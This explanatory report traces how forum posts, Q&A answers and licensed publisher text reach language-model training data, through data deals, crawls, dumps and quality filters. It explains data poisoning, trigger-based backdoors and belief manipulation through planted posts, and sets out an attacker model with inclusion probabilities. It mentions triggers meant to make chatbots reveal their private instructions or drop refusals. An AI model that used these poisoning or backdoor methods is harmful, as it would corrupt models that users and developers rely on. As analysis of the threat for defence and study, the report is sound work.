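# Licensed forums, question sites and publishers as a route for planted content into AI training data

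## How a forum post becomes training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text. Much of that text is user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, answers and edits that people write on discussion forums such as Reddit, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and other places where anyone can write, including the comment sections of news pages. AI developers long collected this content from the open web without paying. Since 2024 some have also bought it through data licences, which are contracts that give a developer access to a platform's or publisher's content for payment. Google pays Reddit 60 million dollars a year for such a licence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025). OpenAI has a similar agreement with Reddit, and Stack Overflow has agreements with both Google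 and OpenAI.

Paying for the text doesn't change who writes it. Someone who wants to change what a model does may post on a forum because a developer will later train the model on it. Such text is planted content. An early blog post, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, warned that anyone can plant data with a public post, without a break-in, and predicted a new kind of spam aimed at models instead of people. The post's own experiment added examples directly to a small training file, though, so it leaves open whether planting data through a forum works.

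### An answer about a dripping tap

In an invented example, someone on a home-repair forum asks how to stop a kitchen tap from dripping. Another user explains in two paragraphs how to shut off the water, take the tap apart, look for a worn rubber washer and fit a new one. The user ends by recommending washers from a firm called Tarnbrook, claiming they last longer than others. The repair advice is sound, but readers cannot tell whether the recommendation comes from a happy customer or from Tarnbrook's marketing department.

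The reply goes through the platform before it reaches any AI developer. Spam checks or volunteer moderators may remove it, and other users vote it up or down. Votes mostly decide how high the reply appears on the page, but people who build training collections have long used them as a sign of quality too. The Pile, an early public collection, kept only the top three answers with at least three upvotes from each question on Stack Exchange (the network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow), according to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). *Dolma* (2024) describes a similar rule for Reddit in another open collection, whose builders dropped comments with fewer than three votes, along with posts that moderators had removed or authors had deleted. Rules like these let the platform's users make part of the developer's selection, and a person with several accounts can vote several times.

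### Three routes to a developer

If the tap answer stays up and collects a few votes, it can reach a developer through a licensed feed, a web crawl or a bulk download.

A licensed feed is the content that a platform delivers under a data licence, often continuously through a programming interface (API). An API lets one computer system request data from another in a fixed format. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* describes real-time, structured content that Google may display, train on and otherwise use, together with "enhanced signals" that help it understand the posts. Google doesn't list these signals, but votes, dates and account histories are likely candidates.

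Web crawling requires no contract. Automated programs called crawlers visit public pages and store what they find as crawled text. Common Crawl is the best-known public archive of this text. A crawler stores the whole page, so the tap answer arrives with the question, the other replies, the menus and the cookie notice. Other software then extracts the readable text from the page's code and can lose replies when it does. Sites can ask crawlers to stay away. Stack Exchange now does this by default for all crawlers except those on a list of verified bots maintained by Cloudflare, a web-infrastructure company.

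A dump is a file in which a platform publishes its whole archive for bulk download. Stack Exchange released dumps for years through the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes turning these dumps into training documents, with questions and answers in the order they appear on the site. In July 2024 the company changed the terms, and users now have to log in and agree not to train a large language model on the file, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI and the rest*.

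Dumps still circulate. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is an unofficial re-upload by volunteers, with data to the end of 2025. The volunteers say that since June 2025 the company has put watermarks, junk rows that mark a copy, into some of its dumps. If so, the platform itself is a source of planted text. Dumps also still reach training sets. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, lists among its sources a Stack Exchange dump dated 30 September 2024, more than two months after the change.

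One post can take several of these routes. Google says its contract with Reddit does not change its use of publicly crawlable content, so a Reddit post may reach the company through both the feed and a crawl. Developers try to remove duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of twenty consecutive words or word pieces. But a crawled page containing a whole thread may share far fewer of its 20-grams with a feed record containing a single answer, in which case both copies stay.

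The routes matter to anyone who wants to trace or withdraw a post. A feed can preserve more of a post's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and when. It can include the account name and date with each answer, whereas a crawl reliably keeps only the page's address and the time of the visit. If moderators delete the tap answer on Thursday, a copy taken on Monday remains unless the developer deletes it too.

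### Curation, pretraining and fine-tuning

Whatever the route, the developer puts the raw text through a curation pipeline, which extracts, filters and deduplicates it before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually complete example, from the raw crawl to the finished chatbot. Early in such a pipeline, simple rules remove pages that are too short, repetitive or in the wrong language. A small model called a quality classifier then scores documents by their similarity to examples chosen as good, so that the developer can drop those with low scores.

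Filtering can repeat a page as well as keep or drop it. Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of web pages about science and software, and let the best-scoring pages appear up to seven times. In one illustration, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The tap answer might therefore be dropped, or appear in the training data once or several times. None of these steps is meant to catch an advertisement, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that quality filters score whole documents and were not designed to detect planted passages.

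The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It predicts one token at a time, each a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The tap answer changes the weights along with all the other text and leaves no separate entry that an engineer could look up and delete, so removing a planted passage afterwards may require training again from scratch.

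Forum text can be used again after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues followed pretraining with a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which was a synthetic set of questions and answers called Reddit To Flashcards. OLMo 2's Stack Exchange material also entered at this stage. If a model rewrites the tap thread as a flashcard, the card may read "What usually makes a tap drip? A worn washer", with or without the Tarnbrook sentence.

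The last stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set, typically of example conversations; training on which of two replies is better; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of commercial models often check these smaller sets by hand, while a pretraining collection is too large for that. Pretraining is therefore the natural target for an attacker who can only post in public, but the effect has to outlast the fine-tuning.

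### Poisoning, backdoors and beliefs

Poisoning a model means changing its behaviour by getting planted content into its training data. For example, pranksters would poison a model if they answered so many cooking questions in limericks that a model trained on those answers used limericks when users asked about soup.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular phrase, called the trigger, is in the input. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a simple backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. If the trigger is "purple teapot", the model answers "Lisbon" when asked for the capital of Portugal, but writes nonsense when "purple teapot" follows the question. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason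 to type it.

Belief manipulation is poisoning that makes a model favour a claim or product without a trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a model that always prefers HP printers to Epson ones and a model that believes California is larger than Texas. The Tarnbrook washers are another example. A false statement about the size of Texas is easy to check, but a preference for a washer is harder to judge, because many honest customers could have taught the model the same preference. Only the source of the text distinguishes a planted preference from an honest one, and little trace of that source remains by the end of training.

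### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat the tap answer without being trained on it. In retrieval, software fetches pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its reply. The Tarnbrook recommendation could appear in a chatbot's answer the same day somebody posts it. If the moderators delete the post, the recommendation drops out once the search system updates. Through training, the recommendation can't appear until a developer has collected the text and trained and released a new model, but it then stays for as long as people use that model.

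Training and retrieval are easy to confuse, partly because the same contract can cover both. Stack Overflow (2024) presented its deal with OpenAI as a way to strengthen language models and to show its answers directly in ChatGPT. Its announcement with Google separates the two uses a little more clearly, describing Gemini for Google Cloud, an assistant for programmers, as "already trained" on public information and adding that Stack Overflow would now also supply it with answers through an API. When a chatbot names Tarnbrook, the user can't see whether it fetched a page a second ago or learned the name in training a year earlier. A link to the forum thread suggests retrieval. Asking again with web search switched off is a better test, though even then the model may have picked up its preference from some other text. Without such a check, a news story about a chatbot that repeated a planted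 post is weak evidence that its training data was poisoned.

Planted content can also work through training and retrieval together. Anthropic describes a case in which somebody puts a trigger phrase on a website, so that a model with the matching backdoor breaks down when it retrieves the page. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might want this to keep chatbots from reusing its articles.

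### The attacker

The relevant attacker for forums and question sites is fairly weak. Graf and colleagues describe someone who uses the web through ordinary accounts, possibly many of them controlled by one program. This attacker has no access to the developer's code, data or model and doesn't know which pages or posts the developer uses. Graf and colleagues do assume the attacker can run the filtering tools that open projects have released. Platform employees, hackers who get into a developer's systems and paid workers who write fine-tuning examples all have more power and raise different problems.

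An attacker in this position deals in probabilities. The inclusion probability is the chance that one planted item ends up in the final training set. For web pages Graf and colleagues split it into factors:

P(included) = P(the page accepts the text) × P(the crawl and text extraction capture it) × P(curation keeps it)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With made-up values of one half, one half and one tenth, the product is 2.5%, so an attacker would need about forty attempts on average for each item that gets through. For a licensed feed, the middle factor should be close to one, because the platform supplies the text directly and no software has to extract it from a web page. The result then depends more on moderation beforehand and any curation by the buyer afterwards.

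Many laboratory studies don't examine how planted text gets into training data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can already insert a fixed share of the pretraining text, in most of their work one token in every thousand, and test what that text does to the model. Anthropic, whose own experiments included some with only 100 or 250 planted documents, considers getting chosen text included at all to be the attacker's main difficulty.

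The kind of content people plant depends on their motive. Tarnbrook wants promotion, which works best as belief manipulation, since the firm gains only if ordinary customers see the effect. Propaganda works the same way, but with a political claim instead of a claim about a washer. Graf and colleagues compare it to influence campaigns on social media, with the model passing the message on to its users. A saboteur wants to make the model worse, perhaps by making it produce nonsense about a certain subject. Somebody who plants a hidden trigger may plan to use it themselves later, for example to make a chatbot reveal its private instructions or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

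### Two separate questions

Developers might filter text they pay for more lightly than text they crawl, but that alone would not determine whether someone could plant content on a forum, question site or publisher's page and have it reach a training set. A developer might barely check a licensed feed, and planting could still fail because the platform's moderators are strict. Or the developer might filter both sources equally hard, and planted text could still pass because it is well written.

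The evidence on planting is piecemeal. Observed cases on platforms show whether people try it and how much moderators miss. Measurements of curation pipelines provide estimates of the probability that planted text enters training data, and controlled experiments in which researchers train models on text they poisoned themselves show what happens after that. Cases in AI products come closest to what users experience, but researchers must first determine whether each one resulted from training or retrieval. Testing the whole process on a live forum would mean deceiving real people, and Graf and colleagues simulated their injections to avoid harming real sites and users.

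Evidence on whether licensed text is filtered more lightly can come from contracts and court filings, which can show what a buyer receives and what the seller promises about it, and from published recipes, which show which filters a developer applies to which source. The fullest recipes come from open projects such as Olmo and the Common Pile, which work from crawls and public dumps, while the known buyers of Reddit's and Stack Overflow's feeds are Google and OpenAI. The way open projects handle forum text is therefore only indirect evidence of how those two companies handle a licensed feed.

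## What contracts, filings and lawsuits say about licensed data

Google, OpenAI and Reddit have not published their contracts. Outsiders know about them from the companies' announcements, Reddit's reports to investors, remarks by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, and news stories that often rely on unnamed sources. These give a fair idea of what the buyers pay and how they may use the text, but reveal very little about who checks it.

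### Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI

Reddit began charging companies for commercial use of its API in 2023. In February 2024, Tong, Wang and Coulter reported in *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* that Google would train its models on Reddit's content. Three people told them about the deal, but only one gave the price, about $60 million a year. Both companies declined to comment.

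OpenAI followed with its own Reddit contract in May 2024. The contract allows OpenAI to display Reddit's posts and train on them, as Counts and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit's largest investors*. The companies did not disclose the price, but CJR gives an estimate of about $70 million a year.

Before Reddit first sold shares to the public in 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its accounts for 2025, reports $140.0 million of revenue from everything except advertising, up from $114.7 million in 2024 and $15.2 million in 2023. Advertising revenue in 2025 was almost fifteen times as much.

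According to the same note, Reddit still had $143.7 million to come at the end of 2025 under contracts of more than a year, most of them for content licensing. It expected $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. The drop of nearly 80% suggests that most of the 2024 contracts would run out by about the end of 2026 unless the buyers renewed. The note doesn't name the buyers.

### Stack Overflow, publishers and Wikipedia

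Like Reddit, Stack Overflow has deals with Google (from February 2024) and OpenAI (from May 2024), but its announcements are vaguer than Reddit's about training.

News and magazine publishers mostly sell text written by their own staff, so a stranger can't add to it as easily as to a forum thread. Their deals differ in whether they mention training. In December 2023, OpenAI and Axel Springer, the German owner of Business Insider and Politico, announced that OpenAI would use the articles for training and for answers in ChatGPT. Business Insider alone reportedly secured $10 million a year (Robison, 2024, *Reddit's reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*). News Corp, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 that OpenAI could show its articles to users and "enhance its products" with them, which is broad enough to include training. When Condé Nast and Hearst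 signed with OpenAI later that year, their announcements were about displaying articles in ChatGPT.

Meta signed AI licensing deals with seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. News Corp reportedly signed a three-year contract with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and Condé Nast's deal became known in November 2026. An executive at People Inc. called his company's agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". If the fee is flat, Meta pays the same for everything as for a careful selection, so it has no financial reason to sort the articles before collecting them.

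Digiday adds that these contracts are now valuable to journalism businesses mainly for retrieval, which it calls inference. Outsiders often can't tell which use a contract covers. When CNN announced a deal with Google in October 2026, it did not disclose whether Google may train on CNN's reporting, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*.

Wikipedia is unusual because anyone can edit it and reuse its text under an open licence. Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the foundation behind Wikipedia, therefore pay for fast, machine-readable delivery of text they could otherwise download for free.

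| Date | Parties | What the buyer gets | Is training covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2021 | Wikimedia Enterprise and its customers | Live feeds and full copies of Wikipedia and its sister projects | The open licence already allows reuse |
| December 2023 | OpenAI and Axel Springer | Articles for ChatGPT's answers and for training | Yes |
| January 2024, made public in February | Google and Reddit | Live, structured posts through an API | Yes |
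| February 2024 | Google and Stack Overflow | Answers through an API, for a programming assistant | Unclear |
| May 2024 | OpenAI and Stack Overflow | Answers through an API, for ChatGPT and for better models | Implied |
| May 2024 | OpenAI and Reddit | Posts for display and for training | Yes |
| May 2024 | OpenAI and News Corp | Current and archived articles | Implied |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Condé Nast | Magazine articles for ChatGPT | Not stated |
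| October 2024 | OpenAI and Hearst | Magazine and newspaper articles for ChatGPT | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Meta and seven publishers | Articles for its Llama models | Unclear |
| 2026 | Meta and News Corp; Meta and Condé Nast | Articles, on terms the companies have not published | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Google and CNN | Articles for experimental AI features | Not stated |

### What a feed adds to a crawl

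A crawler stores a whole thread as one page, while a licensee can get a separate record for each reply. Reddit's ordinary API returns each comment with its account name, posting time, score, the comment it answers and whether the author has edited it. The licensed feeds presumably include at least these details, which a buyer could use to filter out, for example, replies from day-old accounts.

The feed is also live, and OpenAI and Reddit said in their joint statement that the deal would help OpenAI's tools "especially on recent topics". But a comment that reaches the buyer seconds after its author posts it has no votes, and probably no moderator has seen it. If moderators remove the Tarnbrook recommendation on the first evening, a crawler that comes a month later won't collect it, but the live feed will already have delivered it. The live feed is safer than crawling only if the buyer waits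 before using new posts or later corrects its copy.

Reddit has a way to pass some corrections on to companies that license its data. In its 2025 complaint against Anthropic, it described a "Compliance API" that automatically notifies licensees when a user deletes a post or comment so that they can delete it too. Reddit presented this as a privacy protection that its users lose when a company takes their posts without a licence. Its public rules also require developers who use the ordinary API to remove content that users have deleted, and prohibit training on users' posts without the rights holder's permission.

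Reddit designed these deletion notices for people who want to withdraw their own posts. Marketers don't want to withdraw the recommendations they plant, so a moderator or Reddit's spam software usually takes them down. It is unclear whether the buyer also gets a notice of these removals, which matter most for planted content. A notice that arrives after a training run can only keep the post out of the next model.

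### The lawsuits

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its text without a contract. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court over unauthorised use of its content and breach of its terms. According to CJR, Reddit alleges that Anthropic's crawlers returned to the site more than a hundred thousand times after the company claimed to have stopped them. Anthropic disputes the claims. Much of the argument since has been about which court should hear the case, and in March 2026 a federal court held a hearing on whether to send it back to the state court.

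In October 2025 Reddit also sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three data-scraping firms in federal court in New York. The suit relies on the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical barriers, and Reddit's evidence includes a test post it set as a trap. Both cases were still pending in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs 'Would Not Exist' Without Reddit Data*.

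Neither case depends on the quality of the text. Reddit wants to show that its posts are valuable and that others took them without paying, so it has little reason to bring up spam. The suits could still incidentally produce evidence about filtering, since records of what a developer collected and discarded might become public if either case reaches the exchange of internal documents.

### Renewal talks and the log-in plan

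By autumn 2025 Reddit was preparing for its next negotiation with Google. CJR, citing Bloomberg, reports that Reddit executives had floated a price that would rise as Reddit became more important to AI answers, and an arrangement to encourage Google's users to contribute to the forums. Under the second proposal, Google would send Reddit people whose posts it would later train on. This would presumably bring more honest answers and more planted ones, and the reports don't describe any plan to tell them apart.

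The talks had produced no public result by the following summer. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed internally whether to end Google's access to its content for AI training. Google's AI answers were reducing traffic to other sites, and Reddit's leaders doubted the deal still benefited the company, according to the business site Quartz. Data licensing brought in $39 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 6% of Reddit's revenue.

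Reddit reported its second-quarter results on 30 July without announcing a new licence, and its shares fell 21% the next day. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said the company was "talking to our partners". The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit's executives want chatbots to name Reddit as the source of an answer and send users to the site.

On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would require users to log in to see most of its content. Reddit plans to test this in a few countries outside the United States before the end of the year. He gave scraping as one reason and said that Reddit would continue to license its posts, under deals with "guardrails that protect our users and our business", according to the broadcaster CNA. He also complained that Google was "crawling us as hard as ever" while sending fewer visitors. In the third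 quarter 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million average daily visitors, or 59%, were not logged in, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026).

Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic* notes that in early November it was still unknown whether Google would renew its data licence with Reddit. A separate contract, under which Reddit buys cloud computing from Google, is easy to mistake for a renewal. At the end of October, Reddit extended that contract to 2029 and committed to spending $580 million over three years, as Mehraj reports in *Les actions de Reddit s'effondrent*. That averages about $193 million a year from Reddit to Google, more than three times the reported price of the data licence.

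The log-in plan is the latest in a series of barriers. Reddit blocked most automated crawlers in 2024, and in August 2025 it began blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages, from most of its pages. It has also limited its public API and its RSS feeds, which let other software follow new posts, according to appgefahren's *Reddit macht dicht*. Scraping has continued, and Spider's Web reports in *Reddit ma dość podbierania treści. Ucierpimy na tym* (2026) that Huffman says the great majority of unauthorised scraping goes through pages anyone can open without logging in.

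If most of those pages close, a developer who wants new Reddit text will have to buy a licence, break Reddit's terms by scraping from logged-in accounts, or make do with old copies. Buying will then be more attractive than it was when anyone with a crawler could collect the same posts for free. How much more attractive will depend on which pages Reddit closes. Huffman wants to keep the front page open and let visitors from search engines or shared links see the post they came for, so crawlers will still be able to reach some text.

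A log-in wall limits who can read Reddit but does little to limit who can post, since posting already requires an account and Huffman has said that logging in doesn't mean giving Reddit a real name. Tarnbrook's marketing department could carry on as before. Its recommendation would reach fewer AI developers through crawls, but Google and OpenAI would still receive it through their feeds as long as they had a licence. The wall would also make it harder for outsiders to check what was on a page and when, though Huffman says Reddit still gives researchers and universities free access, which may partly offset this.

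### What the documents leave out

The public terms of Reddit's data deals mostly protect Reddit and its users. Huffman told Counts and Ghaffary that a typical contract may govern how long a summary of a Reddit post can appear in Google's search results, or whether the buyer has to show Reddit's brand. He has also said that Reddit doesn't want its data used to identify people, target ads at them or replace Reddit itself. No announcement, filing or interview described here mentions a term that protects the buyer from planted content, such as a duty on Reddit to filter posts or remove spam before delivery, a warranty that real users wrote the posts, or liability if planted content harms a model. The same is true of the Stack Overflow, publisher and Wikimedia deals.

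Such clauses may exist in unpublished contract terms. Contracts of this size usually allocate some risk between the parties, and a company that pays $60 million a year has lawyers who could ask for a warranty. The absence of such clauses from public documents is therefore only weak evidence that the buyers went without one.

Reddit has said more about quality to investors. In a draft of Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the document it prepared for its share sale, Huffman described a store of "authentic and constantly updated human-generated experience" that he expected to be a key part of training future language models. In the same letter he praised Reddit for letting people stay anonymous, and wrote that the company could "mostly stay out of the way" of its communities. Anonymity helps people who ask about alcoholism or coming out, but it also protects a Tarnbrook employee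 who poses as a customer.

Two years later, Huffman gave a similar answer about posts that people write with ChatGPT and paste into Reddit. According to Search Engine Journal, he indicated that the company would leave these posts to its users, who already vote them down, instead of making a policy. Licensees therefore depend on votes for much of the quality control, and the votes come some time after a post appears.

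Google and OpenAI have not disclosed what they do with a Reddit post once they receive it. The public record on the contracts doesn't show whether paying for data leads a company to trust it and check it less, or to check it more carefully to get its money's worth. It also doesn't show whether Reddit could require the deletion of posts Google already holds if the licence ended.

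## How forum text and crawled text are filtered

Outsiders can't see what Google or OpenAI does with a licensed feed, but several developers have published their training recipes, which list a model's data sources and processing steps. Some recipes treat forum text as a separate source, so readers can compare the steps for Reddit or Stack Exchange with those for crawled pages.

"Lighter filtering" can mean several things. A developer may run fewer quality filters on forum text than on crawled text, or sample forum text more heavily than its share of the available text. It may also use forum text as the standard for judging other text, or make less effort to find planted content in forum text.

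Some early recipes filtered forum text less than crawled text or sampled it more, but recent open recipes mostly do neither. Forum text is now part of the standard for judging other text. The open recipes have no step designed to find planted text in forum or crawled text.

### Early recipes

For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI built a collection called WebText from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for upvotes minus downvotes. The votes served as a quality filter, and *Dolma* cites WebText as a precedent for its own vote rule.

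GPT-3 (2020) needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply, so OpenAI turned to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled a reference mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Li, Fang and colleagues later approximated that mixture in *DataComp-LM* (2024) to test it against other choices. OpenAI also oversampled the pages linked from Reddit, which made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix, according to its paper on GPT-3.

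The Pile used a classifier to favour crawled pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. It filtered its Stack Exchange text with the vote rule instead, and gave that text two passes in the mix for every pass over the crawled pages.

Meta's LLaMA (2023) is the clearest early case of forum text passing through fewer filters than crawled text. Meta removed duplicates from its crawled pages, sorted them by language and kept those that resembled Wikipedia. For Stack Exchange, it took the 28 largest sites, removed the HTML tags and sorted the answers by score, but reported no minimum score. Stack Exchange made up only about 2% of the training mix, however, and Meta repeated its text no more often than the crawled text during training.

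### Reddit and the web in Dolma

*Dolma* is the best recipe for a direct comparison because it describes separate steps for Reddit and Common Crawl. Its builders also tried to follow other developers' known practices, so that researchers could study models "developed behind closed doors" by proxy.

The builders kept crawled pages that a language classifier rated as probably English and removed very common paragraphs, such as menus. These steps cut the text from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. They then applied rules about the form of the text, such as dropping paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Two classifiers removed hateful and sexual sentences, other software masked email addresses and phone numbers, and the builders deleted duplicate web addresses, documents and paragraphs. They chose not to use a classifier for general quality.

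The Reddit text came from Pushshift, an archive that outsiders compiled from the site. The builders applied the vote rule and dropped deleted and moderator-removed posts, comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, and anything over 40,000. They also excluded posts that their authors had marked as adult and everything from 26,123 banned or sexual subreddits (Reddit's individual forums). They used the same classifiers for hateful and sexual text as for the crawl. If a post contained an email address or phone number, they removed the whole post instead of masking the address or number.

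*Dolma* put Reddit text through at least as many filters as web text, including most of the same ones and a set that depended on what Reddit's users and moderators had done. The finished collection has about 377 million Reddit documents, while *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) counted about 6.25 billion posts and comments in an earlier version of the archive. The archive had grown by the time it was used for *Dolma*, so at most about 6% of Reddit's posts and comments got through. For the web, the finished text is a little under 6% of the starting volume. The Reddit figure counts documents and the web figure counts bytes, so the match is partly coincidence, but neither figure suggests that Reddit text was filtered more lightly.

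The vote rule has weaknesses as a check on quality, however. *Dolma* justifies it by saying that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and those that start quarrels, and doesn't mention spam as a reason. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* notes that Reddit also alters scores slightly to confuse spam bots, so a comment with a true score of two might pass a threshold of three.

The way the builders arranged Reddit threads matters more for planted content. They tried making every post and comment a separate document, joining comments into dialogues, and keeping whole threads together. Small test models did best with separate documents, so the final collection uses that format. If a plumber replies to the Tarnbrook recommendation by saying that the washers crumble within a month, the model receives the recommendation and the objection as two unrelated texts, possibly billions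 of tokens apart. A crawled copy of the page would keep them together.

### How a quality classifier is trained

Many recent recipes for training data use a quality classifier, and the most influential classifier comes from Li and colleagues. They built a test bed in which they changed the training text but kept the model design and training procedure fixed, so that differences in the results came from the text. Their classifier runs on fastText, a program that learns to sort texts by the words in them and is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

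1. They collected 200,000 examples of good text. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers made for training chatbots. The rest came from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. They joined each question to its top-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the question had a score of at least 0, the answer had at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments.
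2. They drew 200,000 pages at random from a cleaned web crawl and labelled them as bad text. Nobody had judged these pages individually, and many were presumably fine.
3. They trained fastText to tell the two groups apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. For any new document, the program then gives the probability that it belongs with the good examples.
4. They scored every document in the crawl and kept the top 10%.

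To test the method, Li and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights on 138 billion tokens each and compared them on 22 tasks, using a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The model scored 41.0 when the classifier used the forum and chatbot examples as its standard, 37.5 when it used a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 when it used Wikipedia alone. A model trained without any classifier scored 38.3, higher than with either of the two more traditional standards.

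Li and colleagues also tested other ways of judging quality. Selecting pages from sites that many other sites link to was no better than taking a random sample. Asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training helped a little, but less than fastText did. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

The low-compute method that worked best therefore uses Reddit answers as examples of good writing, and others have adopted it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists the same classifier among its tools for selecting high-quality text. *GneissWeb* (2025), another web collection, combines it with a second classifier trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Ettinger and colleagues trained their own version for Olmo 3, again using answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive as good examples, along with two large sets of chatbot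 conversations.

### Text that resembles a forum answer

A classifier trained this way scores a page by its resemblance to the good examples, with no information about who wrote it, whether it is true or what the writer stood to gain. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly question-and-answer and instruction text on a wide range of topics, rather than the prose of encyclopedias or books. A page that answers a plain question in plain words therefore has an advantage, whatever site it is on.

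Other kinds of writing may start with a disadvantage. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and found that many texts it rated as having a 0% chance of being good were well formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles as low quality because they aren't written as questions and answers. The paper proposes a rival filter, and it supports this claim with examples rather than an error rate. But the explanation fits how the classifier was trained, since ordinary news pages are far more likely to appear among the random web pages than among the good examples.

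Forum text is thus indirectly filtered more lightly. The developer runs the same classifier on crawled forum threads and newspaper articles, but the classifier's standard is based partly on forum writing. The Tarnbrook answer, with its question, clear steps and friendly tone, is close to that standard. The sentence about washers is too small a part of the page to change the score much, so the page would score about the same as an honest answer from a plumber.

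The good examples these classifiers learned from are hard to tamper with. Ettinger and colleagues and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* both cite a 2019 collection of r/ExplainLikeImFive answers, so someone who posts there today can't change what the classifiers learned. If a developer refreshed the good examples from a live feed, new posts could affect the classifiers, and the vote threshold of 5 would be weak protection.

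### Current open recipes

Olmo 3's pretraining mix no longer has a forum source. About 76% of its tokens come from Common Crawl, and the rest come from academic documents, code, mathematical web pages and a very small amount of Wikipedia. A forum thread can still enter through the crawl, but it has to pass the same steps as any other web page.

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, pages with common spam phrases, and non-English text. Deduplication then cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, with 20 levels of quality within each topic, and drew on 3.15 billion of them for the final mix. They then repeated the best-scoring pages. Forum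 text gets no bonus as a source in this process, though a high-scoring thread may be among the repeated pages.

A result from Li and colleagues may help explain why separate forum sources have become less common. They replaced a third of their crawled text with a traditional mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This improved models trained on weakly filtered crawls by up to 2.2 points, but made the model trained on their best-filtered crawl 1.2 points worse. The test models were small, and they tested the sources together, so the effect of Stack Exchange alone is unknown. Still, a developer with a good classifier has less reason to add forum text in bulk.

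Forum text remains in the later stages of training, where developers use smaller amounts of selected material. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that Stack Exchange made up 0.7% and 0.5% of two candidate mixes of 50 billion tokens. Olmo 3's Reddit flashcards were a much larger ingredient. Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits with academic relevance and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. In a short trial, they trained a model on 10 billion tokens, half of them flashcards and half web text. It scored about 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than a model trained on web text alone.

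That gain is a reason to sample Reddit more heavily at this stage, and the team did, although the flashcards amounted to only about a thousandth of the text used in pretraining. Web pages in the same stage had to score in the top 10% for quality, while the Reddit text was selected by subreddit and then rewritten. It isn't obvious which process was stricter.

The Olmo 3 team filtered Wikipedia the least, although anyone can edit it. They removed the formatting and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer, but skipped most of the steps that a crawled page has to pass. Wikipedia's own editors and patrols may justify this trust.

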